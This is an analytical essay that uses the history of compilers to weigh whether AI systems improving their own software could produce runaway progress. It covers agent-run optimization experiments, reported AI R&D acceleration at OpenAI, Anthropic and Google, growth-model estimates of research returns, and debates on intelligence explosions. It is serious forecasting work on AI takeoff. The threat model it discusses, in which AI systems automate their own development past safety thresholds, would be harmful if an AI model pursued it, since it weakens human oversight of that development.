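A better test starts from code that a good engineer has tuned. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released *autoresearch*, a small setup in which an agent edits a training program, trains a language model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model makes better predictions on text it hasn't seen. He ran a version for about two days on nanochat, his project for training small models cheaply. The agent tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, including a missing scaling factor and better settings for the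 optimizer.

Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a larger model, and the time needed to train it to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This 1.12x speedup came on code he had already spent months improving by hand. It applied to the entire training run, whereas AlphaEvolve's kernel sped up a twentieth of one. But the agent ran on a commercial model far larger than nanochat, so the gain didn't make the agent faster or cheaper.

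| Program | Who had tuned it before | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Small training program in Anthropic's tests | nobody | 34 to 52 |
| KernelBench tasks, early 2025 | PyTorch's developers, for general use | 1.8 |
| One kernel in Gemini's training | Google's engineers | 1.23 |
| All of nanochat's training | Karpathy | 1.12 |
| All of Gemini's training | Google's engineers | 1.01 |
| Clang, with Magellan's inlining rule | LLVM's developers, for about two decades | 1.006 |

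The superoptimizers showed the same pattern of large gains on untuned code and small ones on mature programs. Language models can evidently find the improvements a competent engineer would find, and find them sooner, but this doesn't help where engineers have already made those improvements.

### A C compiler written by agents

GCC can compile itself, but people have to write each new version. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether agents could write a compiler on their own. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for nearly 2,000 sessions, without internet access and mostly without supervision. They wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000.

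The compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites. Even with all its optimizations on, it produced less efficient code than GCC does with all optimizations off, although Carlini had made one agent responsible for the efficiency of the output. Clang's unoptimized code takes about 2.4 times as many cycles as its best code on SPEC's programs. If GCC's ratio is similar, code from the agents' compiler would take more than about 2.4 times as long as GCC's best.

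Carlini also used GCC to help the agents debug the new compiler. When all the agents got stuck on the same bug in the Linux build, he had the build compile most of the kernel's files with GCC and only a random few with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the bug had to involve those few files, so each agent could work on a different bug. Agents writing a compiler better than any existing one would have no such reference for speed.

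The new compiler can't compile itself either, because it compiles C and is written in Rust. Carlini reports that toward the end of the project, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked before. Opus 4.6 is now several releases old, and a repeat with current models would probably go better. The experiment shows that agents could reproduce, for the price of a used car, a good part of what compiler developers had worked out by the 1960s, though they did not add to it.

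### Faster researchers

Companies have begun to measure how much of their researchers' work agents can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a second report with the subtitle *The jagged frontier*, came out on November 18. It groups the tasks that researchers handed to agents by how long a person would have needed. As EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes the results, agents finished these shares without human help:

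| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the models may have improved by more or less than these figures suggest.

The success rate also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for running models and serving them to users. Faster software in that second category would directly make AI cheaper to use. AlphaEvolve did well on a kernel because someone had reduced the problem to a function with a measurable running time, but much of the work of serving a model doesn't come in that form.

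A rough calculation shows how much the higher success rate would help. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand, while giving it to an agent and checking the answer takes 15 minutes. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. With a success rate of 23%, the task takes 0.25 + 0.77 × 3, or about 2.6 hours on average. At 46%, it takes about 1.9 hours. If such tasks fill half of a researcher's time, the researcher becomes 1.08 times as productive at the lower rate and 1.23 times at the higher one. Researchers who run several agents at once, or who can rescue a half-finished attempt, would gain more.

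Researchers run several agents at once. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents now run for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, 11 times as much as before. Running time measures activity, so it includes the time agents spend on bad ideas. OpenAI's September report notes that researchers were also running more experiments than ever, but that their computing power had grown a lot in the same period.

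In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff to have frontier agents for three months. Taken literally, 60% of the team with agents would do at least as much as the whole team without them, which implies a speedup of about 1.7. But METR (2026) concluded that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are badly calibrated on such questions. In METR's own trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20% faster.

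The harder part of research has changed less so far. As of August, high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what agents wrote at OpenAI, and people still decided which results to pursue. Researchers complained about the agents' judgment. They credited humans with a sample of the ideas that went into GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training the later GPT-6.2 Astra. If that continues, the speedup will no longer depend on how much time researchers spend on routine tasks.

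Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same data to argue that forecasters have overestimated AI systems. He compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI with the length that benchmark trends imply. By his reconstruction, the September figures are about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 26.7 hours from the benchmarks, 133 times as long. The gap is real, but its size depends on what counts as a failure. Naam acknowledges that researchers sometimes assign tasks that nobody could complete, and benchmarks leave those out.

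### Faster progress

An outside estimate of the rate of progress exists for only one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, including about fifteen interviews and access to internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index combining many benchmarks, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

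METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI assistance alone raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times the old one. If so, the effect is far larger than that of any kernel, and help with ordinary research tasks matters much more than optimizing the training software.

Three things weaken the estimate. It covers well-specified tasks, which models can practice on with automatic feedback, so progress on vaguer work may be slower. When METR included models from every developer, the index had sped up by only 1.4 times. The division between AI and other causes is a judgment, since METR could not compare Anthropic with a version of the company that did not use AI.

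Readers can't check much of the evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In the public version of its August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

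*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for a model released in October, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company. It also finds that some parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. According to *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Google describes its agents in the same report as assistants that greatly increase efficiency. They write most of the company's production code and fix bugs, but people must still review the changes before submission.

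In the same week, by contrast, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in a discussion of Argon that the company was starting a cycle of recursive self-improvement, in which models help to build their successors, according to 凤凰网. In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called this self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

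The statements could all be true. Models can help with every stage of building their successors without speeding up overall progress, if the slowest stages still wait for people or computation. Things may also have changed between October and late November, but the release schedule is poor evidence that they did. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that the four Gemini 4 models released in five weeks offered different trade-offs between speed and depth, and a company can release four variants in a row without improving its best model any faster. Google's October finding came from a formal assessment, so it deserves more weight than the two executives' remarks until the company publishes a newer measurement.

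## Estimating the returns from the record

The round gain *k* describes a program that improves itself in separate rounds, but compilers have improved mostly because more and more people worked on them over seventy years. Comparing that history with forecasts about AI requires a model that relates progress to research effort, and most forecasters borrow theirs from economics.

### The growth model

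The economist Charles Jones proposed the model in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, applied it to software. Let *A* be the efficiency of some kind of software. For a compiler, that is how fast its output runs on a fixed machine. Let *L* be the research effort going into it, such as the number of people at work. Then

```
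dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)
```

where dA/dt is the speed at which efficiency rises and δ is a constant. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *g*:

```
g = δ × L^λ / A^β
```

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, twice as many make progress only 1.41 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results.

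The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, they don't get harder. Once the software's efficiency has doubled, the same team improves it at half the old rate if β is 1, and at a quarter of the old rate if β is 2.

Suppose ten researchers improve a program by 4% a year, with λ = 1 and β = 2. Once the program is twice as fast, the same ten improve it by only 1% a year, and getting back to 4% takes forty researchers. Keeping the rate constant requires four times the effort each time efficiency doubles.

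### Returns as a ratio of growth rates

The returns to research effort, *r*, are defined as λ/β, which is 1/2 in that example. When growth is steady, *r* can be read straight off the record. A steady *g* means that L^λ / A^β isn't changing, so the top and bottom of the fraction must grow at the same rate. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of *L*, and the bottom at β times the growth rate of *A*. Therefore

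```
r = λ / β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of L)
```

If effort grows 8% a year and efficiency 4%, *r* is 0.5. When effort grows steadily for long enough, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so *r* is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Forethought, a research organization that studies advanced AI, defines *r* this way in its report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

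The ratio is easy to calculate but also easy to trust too much, because it assumes that research effort drives progress, which the data often can't confirm. From 1948 to 2014, US productivity grew 1.41% a year while research effort grew 5.15%, which gives an *r* of 0.27. But the two series rose together so smoothly that 67 years of data provide only about three years' worth of information for estimating λ and β separately. Erdil and his co-authors could not rule out, at the usual level of statistical significance, that λ was zero and research effort had made no difference.

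### When the software does the research

Now suppose that an AI system does all the research and that the supply of chips, *C*, stays fixed. Each researcher is a running copy of a program, so software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Effort is then *L* = *C* × *A*, and the growth law becomes

```
dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)
g     = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)
```

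As *A* rises, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β, stays constant if they are equal (*r* = 1), and falls if λ is smaller.

In the past, steady efficiency growth at rate *g* has required effort to grow at *g*/*r*. In the closed loop, effort grows only as fast as efficiency, at *g*. If *r* is below 1, this is too slow to sustain that rate, so efficiency growth slows.

Forethought works through a small example in which each copy of an AI writes one research paper a month. A certain number of papers doubles the software's efficiency, which also doubles the number of copies. The table shows two cases, one where each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last and one where it needs one and a half times as many.

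| Doubling | Copies at work | Papers needed (tripling) | Months | Papers needed (× 1.5) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Research gets harder in both cases, but in the tripling case the difficulty grows faster than the workforce. There *r* is log 2 / log 3, or 0.63. In the other case *r* is log 2 / log 1.5, or 1.7, and the doublings come so quickly that infinitely many fit into eight months.

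Progress can be rapid for a while even if *r* is below 1. In Forethought's example, *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but the software still improves about 30-fold within a year.

The earlier estimates of *k* for SuperCoder (0.13) and VeLO (0.3) are comparable with *r* because they also divided doublings of output by doublings of effort, and the threshold for both is 1. The calculations of *k* gave every round a fixed time budget and did not carry forward the search from earlier rounds, so with *k* below 1 the gains approached a ceiling. In the growth model, research accumulates, so progress with *r* below 1 keeps slowing but never stops.

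### The estimate for compilers

Proebsting's gain of 3.9% a year gives an *r* of 0.78 if research effort grew 5% a year and 0.39 if it grew 10%. The gains of 1% to 2% a year in recent tests give a lower *r*.

| Yearly gain in speed | Effort grows 2.5% | Effort grows 5% | Effort grows 10% | Effort grows 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9% | 1.56 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 2% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
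| 1% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The effort rates in the table are assumptions, not counts of compiler researchers. Rates of 5% to 10% are plausible, since US research as a whole grew about 5% a year. Erdil and his co-authors studied two other mature kinds of software that are better stand-ins for compilers. SAT solvers decide whether a logical formula can be true, and the solvers that check superoptimizers' results build on them. Linear programming software finds the best way to allocate limited resources. The study's growth figures imply that the number of people publishing on each subject rose by 8% or 9% a year. At 8%, Proebsting's rate gives an *r* of about 0.5, and the recent rates give 0.13 to 0.25.

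For *r* to be above 1 at Proebsting's rate, effort must have grown by less than 3.9% a year. Scott dated compiler research from 1955, and growth of 3.9% a year since then would make the field only about 15 times as large today, which is hard to believe. Growth of 5% a year would make it 30 times as large, and 10% nearly 800 times.

The last fifteen years are harder to judge. If the number of people working on compilers has lately grown by only 1% or 2% a year, the same division gives an *r* of around 1.

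The estimate depends heavily on what is counted as effort. Counts of GCC and LLVM contributors include people who add languages, fix bugs or support new chips, none of which speeds up old programs. Counts of conference papers include many optimizations that never reach a commercial compiler, as Robison pointed out. Only growth rates enter the formula, so these mismatches don't affect the estimate if the irrelevant work has grown at the same rate as the relevant work.

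The more serious problem is that a new project grows from almost nothing. If a compiler project goes from 10 contributors to 1,000 in twenty years, it grows 26% a year, and a 2% yearly gain in speed implies an *r* of 0.08. But many of the newcomers may have moved over from other compilers. If the number of compiler engineers worldwide grew by 5% a year over the same period, using that rate instead gives an *r* of 0.4, five times as high. Erdil and colleagues warn of this difference between narrow and broad measures, which is largest when a field is young.

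### A closed loop for compilers

Suppose an AI system takes over all compiler research and runs entirely on code from its own compiler, so that doubling the speed of the code doubles the number of copies at work. If λ = 0.5 and β = 1.25, then *r* is 0.4, close to what Proebsting's rate implies with 10% growth in effort.

Each time speed doubles, further improvements become harder to find, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−1.25), or 0.42. Twice as many copies are then looking for them, which multiplies it by 2^0.5, or 1.41. Together, these effects reduce growth to about 59% of its earlier rate. A compiler that started by improving 3.9% a year would improve 2.3% a year after one doubling and 1.4% after two. The first doubling would take about 24 years and the second about 40. If human researchers did the work instead and their numbers kept growing 10% a year, each doubling would take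 about 18 years.

The value of *r* determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, but how quickly it does so depends on the difference between λ and β. With *r* = 0.4, growth would fall to 35% of its initial rate after one doubling if λ = 1 and β = 2.5, but only to 81% if λ = 0.2 and β = 0.5. We can't distinguish these cases if we can estimate only the ratio *r* from the record.

The example also leaves out the jump in effort when AI takes over. If the system began with 100 times the effort of the people it replaced, then with λ = 0.5 progress would start ten times as fast, at about 39% a year. It would then slow down, returning to the old 3.9% after about 31 years. By then compiled code would be about 22 times as fast as at the start, compared with 3.3 times at the old rate.

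Real compilers probably couldn't deliver that. The growth model sets no limit on improvement, but the searches described earlier found that whole programs could be improved by only a few percent without changing their methods. A burst of effort this large would use up those gains long before the model's diminishing returns brought growth back to its old rate.

### Chess and other software

Stockfish, the chess engine in SPEC's 2026 suite, has some of the best development records of any software. Its developers regularly measure each version's playing strength in Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players. They also know that each doubling of computing speed adds about 99 points. Erdil and colleagues used that rate to convert strength into efficiency, and they measured effort by the number of tests the developers ran each day on their shared testing system.

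Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and the number of tests grew 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of 2.4. A fit of the full growth law to 255 measurements gave λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and an *r* of 0.83, about a third of the simple ratio. The fit allowed for random jumps, such as the one in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network to evaluate positions.

Dividing efficiency growth by effort growth gave the wrong estimate for Stockfish because its growth wasn't steady. A team that never grows still improves its software, and dividing by its zero growth in effort gives infinite returns. The ratio also overstates returns, to a lesser degree, in a field whose efficiency is still growing faster than its effort, because it counts progress that the existing effort would have made anyway as a return on new effort.

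The standard error on the fitted figure is 0.15, so an *r* of 1 is only slightly more than one standard error away. In a closed loop with these values, the growth rate would fall to 94% of its starting value after one doubling. That is close enough to steady that Stockfish's record can't show whether growth would speed up or slow down.

For each of the other kinds of software, the authors had only one average growth rate. They started from a vague prior, with a 90% range for *r* from 0.03 to 37, and updated it on that rate. They measured effort by the number of people publishing on each subject.

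| Software | Efficiency doubles every | *r* from dividing growth rates | Fitted *r* | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All the fitted values are lower than the simple ratios, and only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. That high figure is based on a rough input, derived from a finding that better algorithms had helped SAT solvers at least as much as better hardware and from the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

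All the compiler figures above come from division, so they are probably too high as well. The compiler estimate of 0.78 would fall to about 0.56 if it shrank by as much as the linear programming estimate, and to about 0.27 if it shrank by as much as the chess estimate.

The choice of fields also affects the estimates. Researchers tend to pick fields where they can measure progress, so the estimates probably overstate the returns for software in general. Forethought cites an analysis of many classes of algorithms over several decades, which measured their speed on very large problems. Close to half of the classes barely improved, about a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter doubled more than once a year. Compilers improved more slowly than any field in the table, but faster than the algorithms that barely improved.

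### The estimates for AI research

Ho and Parker Whitfill made similar estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central values of *r* ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals were 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values below 1.

Chan and colleagues then used such values to calculate how fast progress would become after full automation. Averaged over the three fields, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency would make progress 1.31 times as fast. The efficiency of training language models now doubles about every 4.5 months. Starting from that pace, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

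The average λ of 1.40 is hard to accept, because it means that doubling the number of researchers working in parallel more than doubles what they get done. Duplicated work should push λ below 1. If λ is 1 and *r* stays the same, β is 0.72, and the same calculation gives about 23 months instead of 17. With Stockfish's values of λ and β, progress would instead slow to about 60% of its starting pace after nine doublings.

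The AI estimates could be biased in either direction. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers' computing power grew rapidly over the same years, and that some software advances only help much at scale. The transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models, greatly improves large models but helps small ones little. Without growing compute, *r* would be lower than the record suggests. However, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and including them would raise *r*.

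The measure of efficiency doesn't quite match the loop either. *L* = *C* × *A* holds when *A* is the efficiency of running a model, because a model that needs less compute to run can be run in more copies. Existing estimates use the efficiency of training, which yields a more capable model rather than more copies. To apply them to the loop, forecasters have to assume that a model's research output rises in proportion to the training compute it would have needed before the efficiency gains, and nobody has good evidence for that. If one brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones could, the assumption is too pessimistic.

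Growth rates are also hard to interpret in young fields. The figures for computer vision imply that the number of authors nearly doubled every year from 2012 to 2022, because hardly anyone had applied deep learning to vision at the start. A broader count of researchers would have grown more slowly and given a higher *r*. But growth that fast is unlikely to be steady, and unsteady growth made the simple ratio three times too high in chess. The main uncertainty for compilers is how fast effort grew, while for AI both growth rates are very high. Small errors in what counts as effort or efficiency can therefore move *r* across 1 for AI.

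Forecasters estimating *r* for AI also have to decide whether automated researchers could get enough computing power for experiments. The next section covers this dispute.

### What a falling price includes

The price of AI is falling much faster than compiled code is speeding up. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in math, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. If better software accounted for the whole fall, software efficiency would be doubling every 3.2 months.

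Other things lower the price too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price falls 5- to 10-fold a year and attributes this to economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms. Forethought notes that shrinking profit margins also lower prices. Cheaper chips probably explain only a small part of the fall, since *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the price has been falling six times as fast as the price of computing. Developers can also spend more on training a small model so that it costs less to run, which shifts part of the cost from the price per question to training.

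How fast the cost falls also depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell about 24-fold a year on one set of math problems and 3-fold on another.

These differences greatly affect *r*. Suppose research effort on AI doubles every year. If software accounts for the full 13-fold fall in price, efficiency doubles 3.7 times a year and *r* is 3.7. If software accounts for a 5-fold fall, *r* is 2.3, and if for only a 2-fold fall, *r* is 1. A falling price is therefore weak evidence about the returns to research, though it is good evidence that AI will become cheap to use.

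### How long each cycle takes

When *r* is above 1, the growth model reaches infinity in a finite time. With Chan and colleagues' values, infinitely many doublings fit into about 19 months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that any researcher in the field expects this to happen, and examines what would have to be true for growth even to head toward infinity.

Ord writes the closed loop as dA/dt equal to a constant times *A*^*r*, so his *r* is the exponent 1 + λ − β rather than λ/β. Both equal 1 when λ = β, but elsewhere they can differ. In the compiler example above, λ/β is 0.4 and Ord's exponent is 0.25. For the average AI values, both are 1.39 because β is almost exactly 1.

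The equation assumes that every improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, an AI system has to find an improvement, and people or other systems have to build, test and deploy it before it speeds up the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. If the generation time is fixed, only finitely many cycles fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount, so growth can't reach infinity in that period, however large the gains become.

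Suppose each cycle takes three months and adds *A*² to *A*, starting from 1. *A* is 2 after one cycle, then 6, then 42, and 1,806 after a year. This growth is faster than exponential, but *A* stays finite, whereas in the continuous version of the same equation it reaches infinity after three months.

Ord proves that growth reaches a vertical asymptote only if two conditions hold. The cycles must shorten fast enough that infinitely many of them take a finite total time, and *A* must grow without limit over those cycles. If cycles take 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year and so on, they all finish within two years. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year and so on, the total time has no limit, and there is no asymptote even if each cycle brings an enormous gain. When the cycles do shorten fast enough, adding the same small amount to *A* in each one is enough to produce an asymptote.

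Ord thinks generation times are unlikely to approach zero. An agent can revise the software around a model in seconds, but pretraining a new model takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. The quick loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better, so they would soon run out of improvements without progress in the slow ones. If the generation time reaches a floor while each cycle still multiplies *A* by a fixed factor, growth becomes exponential at a faster rate and later flattens as it nears some limit.

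Progress could still be very fast. Ord points out that a tenfold speedup, without any further acceleration, would fit a decade of progress into each year. His argument rules out only the most extreme outcomes, and it makes them hard to recognize early. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, forecasters using the standard equation would conclude it was heading for an asymptote, even though growth rates that rise by a fixed amount each month never produce one.

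Compilers fail Ord's conditions in two ways. When GCC compiles itself, *A* stops growing after one cycle. When people improve GCC, *A* keeps growing, but a new release takes about a year, and a faster compiler shortens only the time developers spend waiting for it. Agents that could invent rewrites and prove them safe would remove much of the remaining time, leaving a cycle spent mostly on building and testing each new version. Faster compiled code would shorten that work too, but only as far as the headroom allows.

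## From compilers to takeoff speed: the argument and its objections

People who doubt that AI progress will run away can turn the record of compilers into a short argument:

1. Compilers are software that improves software, including themselves.
2. Their gains were small and leveled off.
3. AI systems that improve AI systems resemble compilers in the ways that matter.
4. So forecasters shouldn't assume that AI progress will compound once AI systems do the research.

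Under this conclusion, a fast takeoff is still possible, but it does not follow from the fact that AI systems will work on their own software.

### Who has made the argument

The best-known version of the argument is Ted Chiang's 2021 New Yorker essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. According to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, the essay responds to the fear that AI programs will keep designing better versions of themselves without end. Chiang gives the example of a programmer who uses a slow compiler to compile a better one, which then compiles itself. Compiling it again produces the same program, as in GCC's bootstrap, so the programmer can make further progress only by writing a better compiler.

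He also considers an AI system as capable as an average programmer but a hundred times as fast. It would do a century of work in a year, but he sees no reason to expect that work to include the research breakthrough that a smarter AI would need. The blog post *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* replies that the steps can be small. A teacher with an IQ of 300 might be unable to produce a student with an IQ of 350 but able to produce one with 301, and fifty such steps cover the distance. That works only if the steps don't shrink. They do shrink for Yudkowsky's time-limited compiler, which gets faster in every round but never passes 1.25 times its original speed.

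Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, examined an older form of the doubt. After watching self-improving programs stall for half a century, some AI researchers used the term "bootstrap fallacy" for the belief that a program could go on improving itself without limit. Lenat's AM and EURISKO came closest to succeeding, and genetic programming, which evolves code by mutation and selection, later stalled too.

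Hall disagreed with them because, by the same reasoning, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. Individual scientists have limits, he argued, but the scientific community shows no upper bound on what it can learn. He concluded that unlimited self-improvement needs a community of AI systems as able as research scientists, which would make any takeoff slower than others feared. He also expected the first human-level AI systems to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. Programming has turned out to be one of the things AI does best, which removes one of his reasons for expecting a delay.

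In a 2017 essay, François Chollet, who created the neural-network toolkit Keras, compared AI with a wider range of systems and wrote that most systems already improve themselves recursively. Better robots build better robots, larger empires can conquer more, and richer investors earn more. In his view, bottlenecks, diminishing returns and outside resistance hold these systems to linear growth or to growth that levels off. He had already argued in *The Singularity is not coming* that science advances linearly even though the number of scientists grows exponentially.

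Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He said that a graph of world GDP refutes Chollet's claim that recursively self-improving systems grow linearly. He also thought Chollet's definition of self-improvement was too loose, because it covers any positive feedback loop, including the chain reaction in a nuclear bomb, which runs much faster than Chollet's examples. Both points are fair, but GDP is weak evidence for a takeoff, because the number of researchers grew faster than economies did, and the same happened with compiled code.

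The most detailed case against runaway AI growth comes from a philosopher, Thorstad (2024), whose *Against the singularity hypothesis* doesn't discuss compilers. He argues that forecasts of runaway AI depend on growth continuing to accelerate over many orders of magnitude, which it rarely does. A famous 1960 model implied that world population would become infinite by 2026, but the population that year is a little over 8 billion. Thorstad's other reasons include bottlenecks, physical limits and the rising difficulty of research. For every billion dollars of research spending, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish are caught first, and the rest are harder to catch whether people or AI systems do the fishing.

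Ideas getting harder to find doesn't settle the matter by itself, however, because the growth model already includes this as β. AI systems doing research don't change β, but they do change how fast the research workforce grows. Thorstad's own example, Moore's law, shows that *r* can be high even when ideas get much harder to find. From 1971 to 2014 the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold, so keeping the law going took 18 times the effort, or about four doublings. Over the same years the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so *r* was about 5.

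That figure counts spending on equipment as well as researchers, so it overstates what extra researchers alone could have done. It shows only that a field can have high returns even as its problems get steeply harder.

Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in chess ratings and similar measures. The linear pattern depends on the choice of units, since chess ratings are logarithmic and each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten. But forecasters who assume that research output grows in proportion to computing efficiency are making an equally unproven choice of units.

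### Who finds the next optimization

Compilers improve themselves only by applying optimizations that people thought of. Once a meaning-preserving compiler has compiled its own source, recompiling that source with the result must produce the same compiler. This follows from logic alone, so bootstrapping a compiler this way gives no evidence about how hard research is. The evidence comes from the seventy years people spent looking for new optimizations. Programs such as Souper also found some, but developers still had to add them to compilers by hand.

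By Amdahl's law, developers who spend 10% of their time waiting for compilations can become at most 1.11 times as productive with a faster compiler, whereas software that did 90% of their work could make them ten times as productive.

The same limit applies to other tools. *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes Ramez Naam's example of Intel, which uses its fastest chips to run the software that helps engineers design the next ones. Chips kept improving, but not explosively. Chan and colleagues accept that better chips feed back into chip design, but think AI may differ because AI systems would do a growing share of the work of producing their successors, up to all of it.

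A complete loop can also return too little. In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a software engineer imagines a company that spends $10 million a year making widgets. It spends another $5 million on research that makes the process 3% more efficient, which saves $300,000 a year. The company needs more than 16 years to earn back the research cost, so it has nothing extra to invest in the next round.

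Software is doing a rapidly growing share of AI research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures showing that AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26%. If the 26% were a share of working time, handing that work over entirely would make researchers at most 1.35 times as productive (1/0.74), before counting any help with the other 74%. That is already above the ceiling for a perfect compiler, but far below what an explosion would need.

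### Do tools that improve tools already count as recursion?

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints their 2008 argument about this question. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools help improve one another and which keeps the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

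Hanson's closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. The team invented the mouse and developed a working hypertext system, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools had not made it unusually productive, even at improving tools. Hanson argued that this was because a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

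Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's team lacked what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own work or changes its own structure. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. Hanson said he wasn't sure he understood the term. Amdahl's law makes it more concrete. A mouse speeds up editing, but editing is a small part of inventing the next tool, so the mouse can speed up the whole process only slightly.

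Even if Hanson is right that progress depends on small insights from a large community, an AI company may soon be able to run such a community on its own computers. Agents already produce many small insights, as Karpathy's did on his training program.

Tim Tyler took the opposite position to Yudkowsky's, on different grounds. His essay *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* uses the example of refactoring programs, which make code easier to maintain and improve by rearranging it without changing what it does. Tyler also argued that there is no single human level for machines to cross, since they overtake people in one domain after another.

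On the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky said that he had already dealt with the self-optimizing compiler example. Tyler answered that his own essay was months older, and asked whether the objection was that compilers lack "insight", as if a program either had insight or didn't. In Tyler's view, machines acquire it through thousands or even millions of tiny steps. The clearest reply came from another reader, who said that the machines weren't writing the code for any of those steps.

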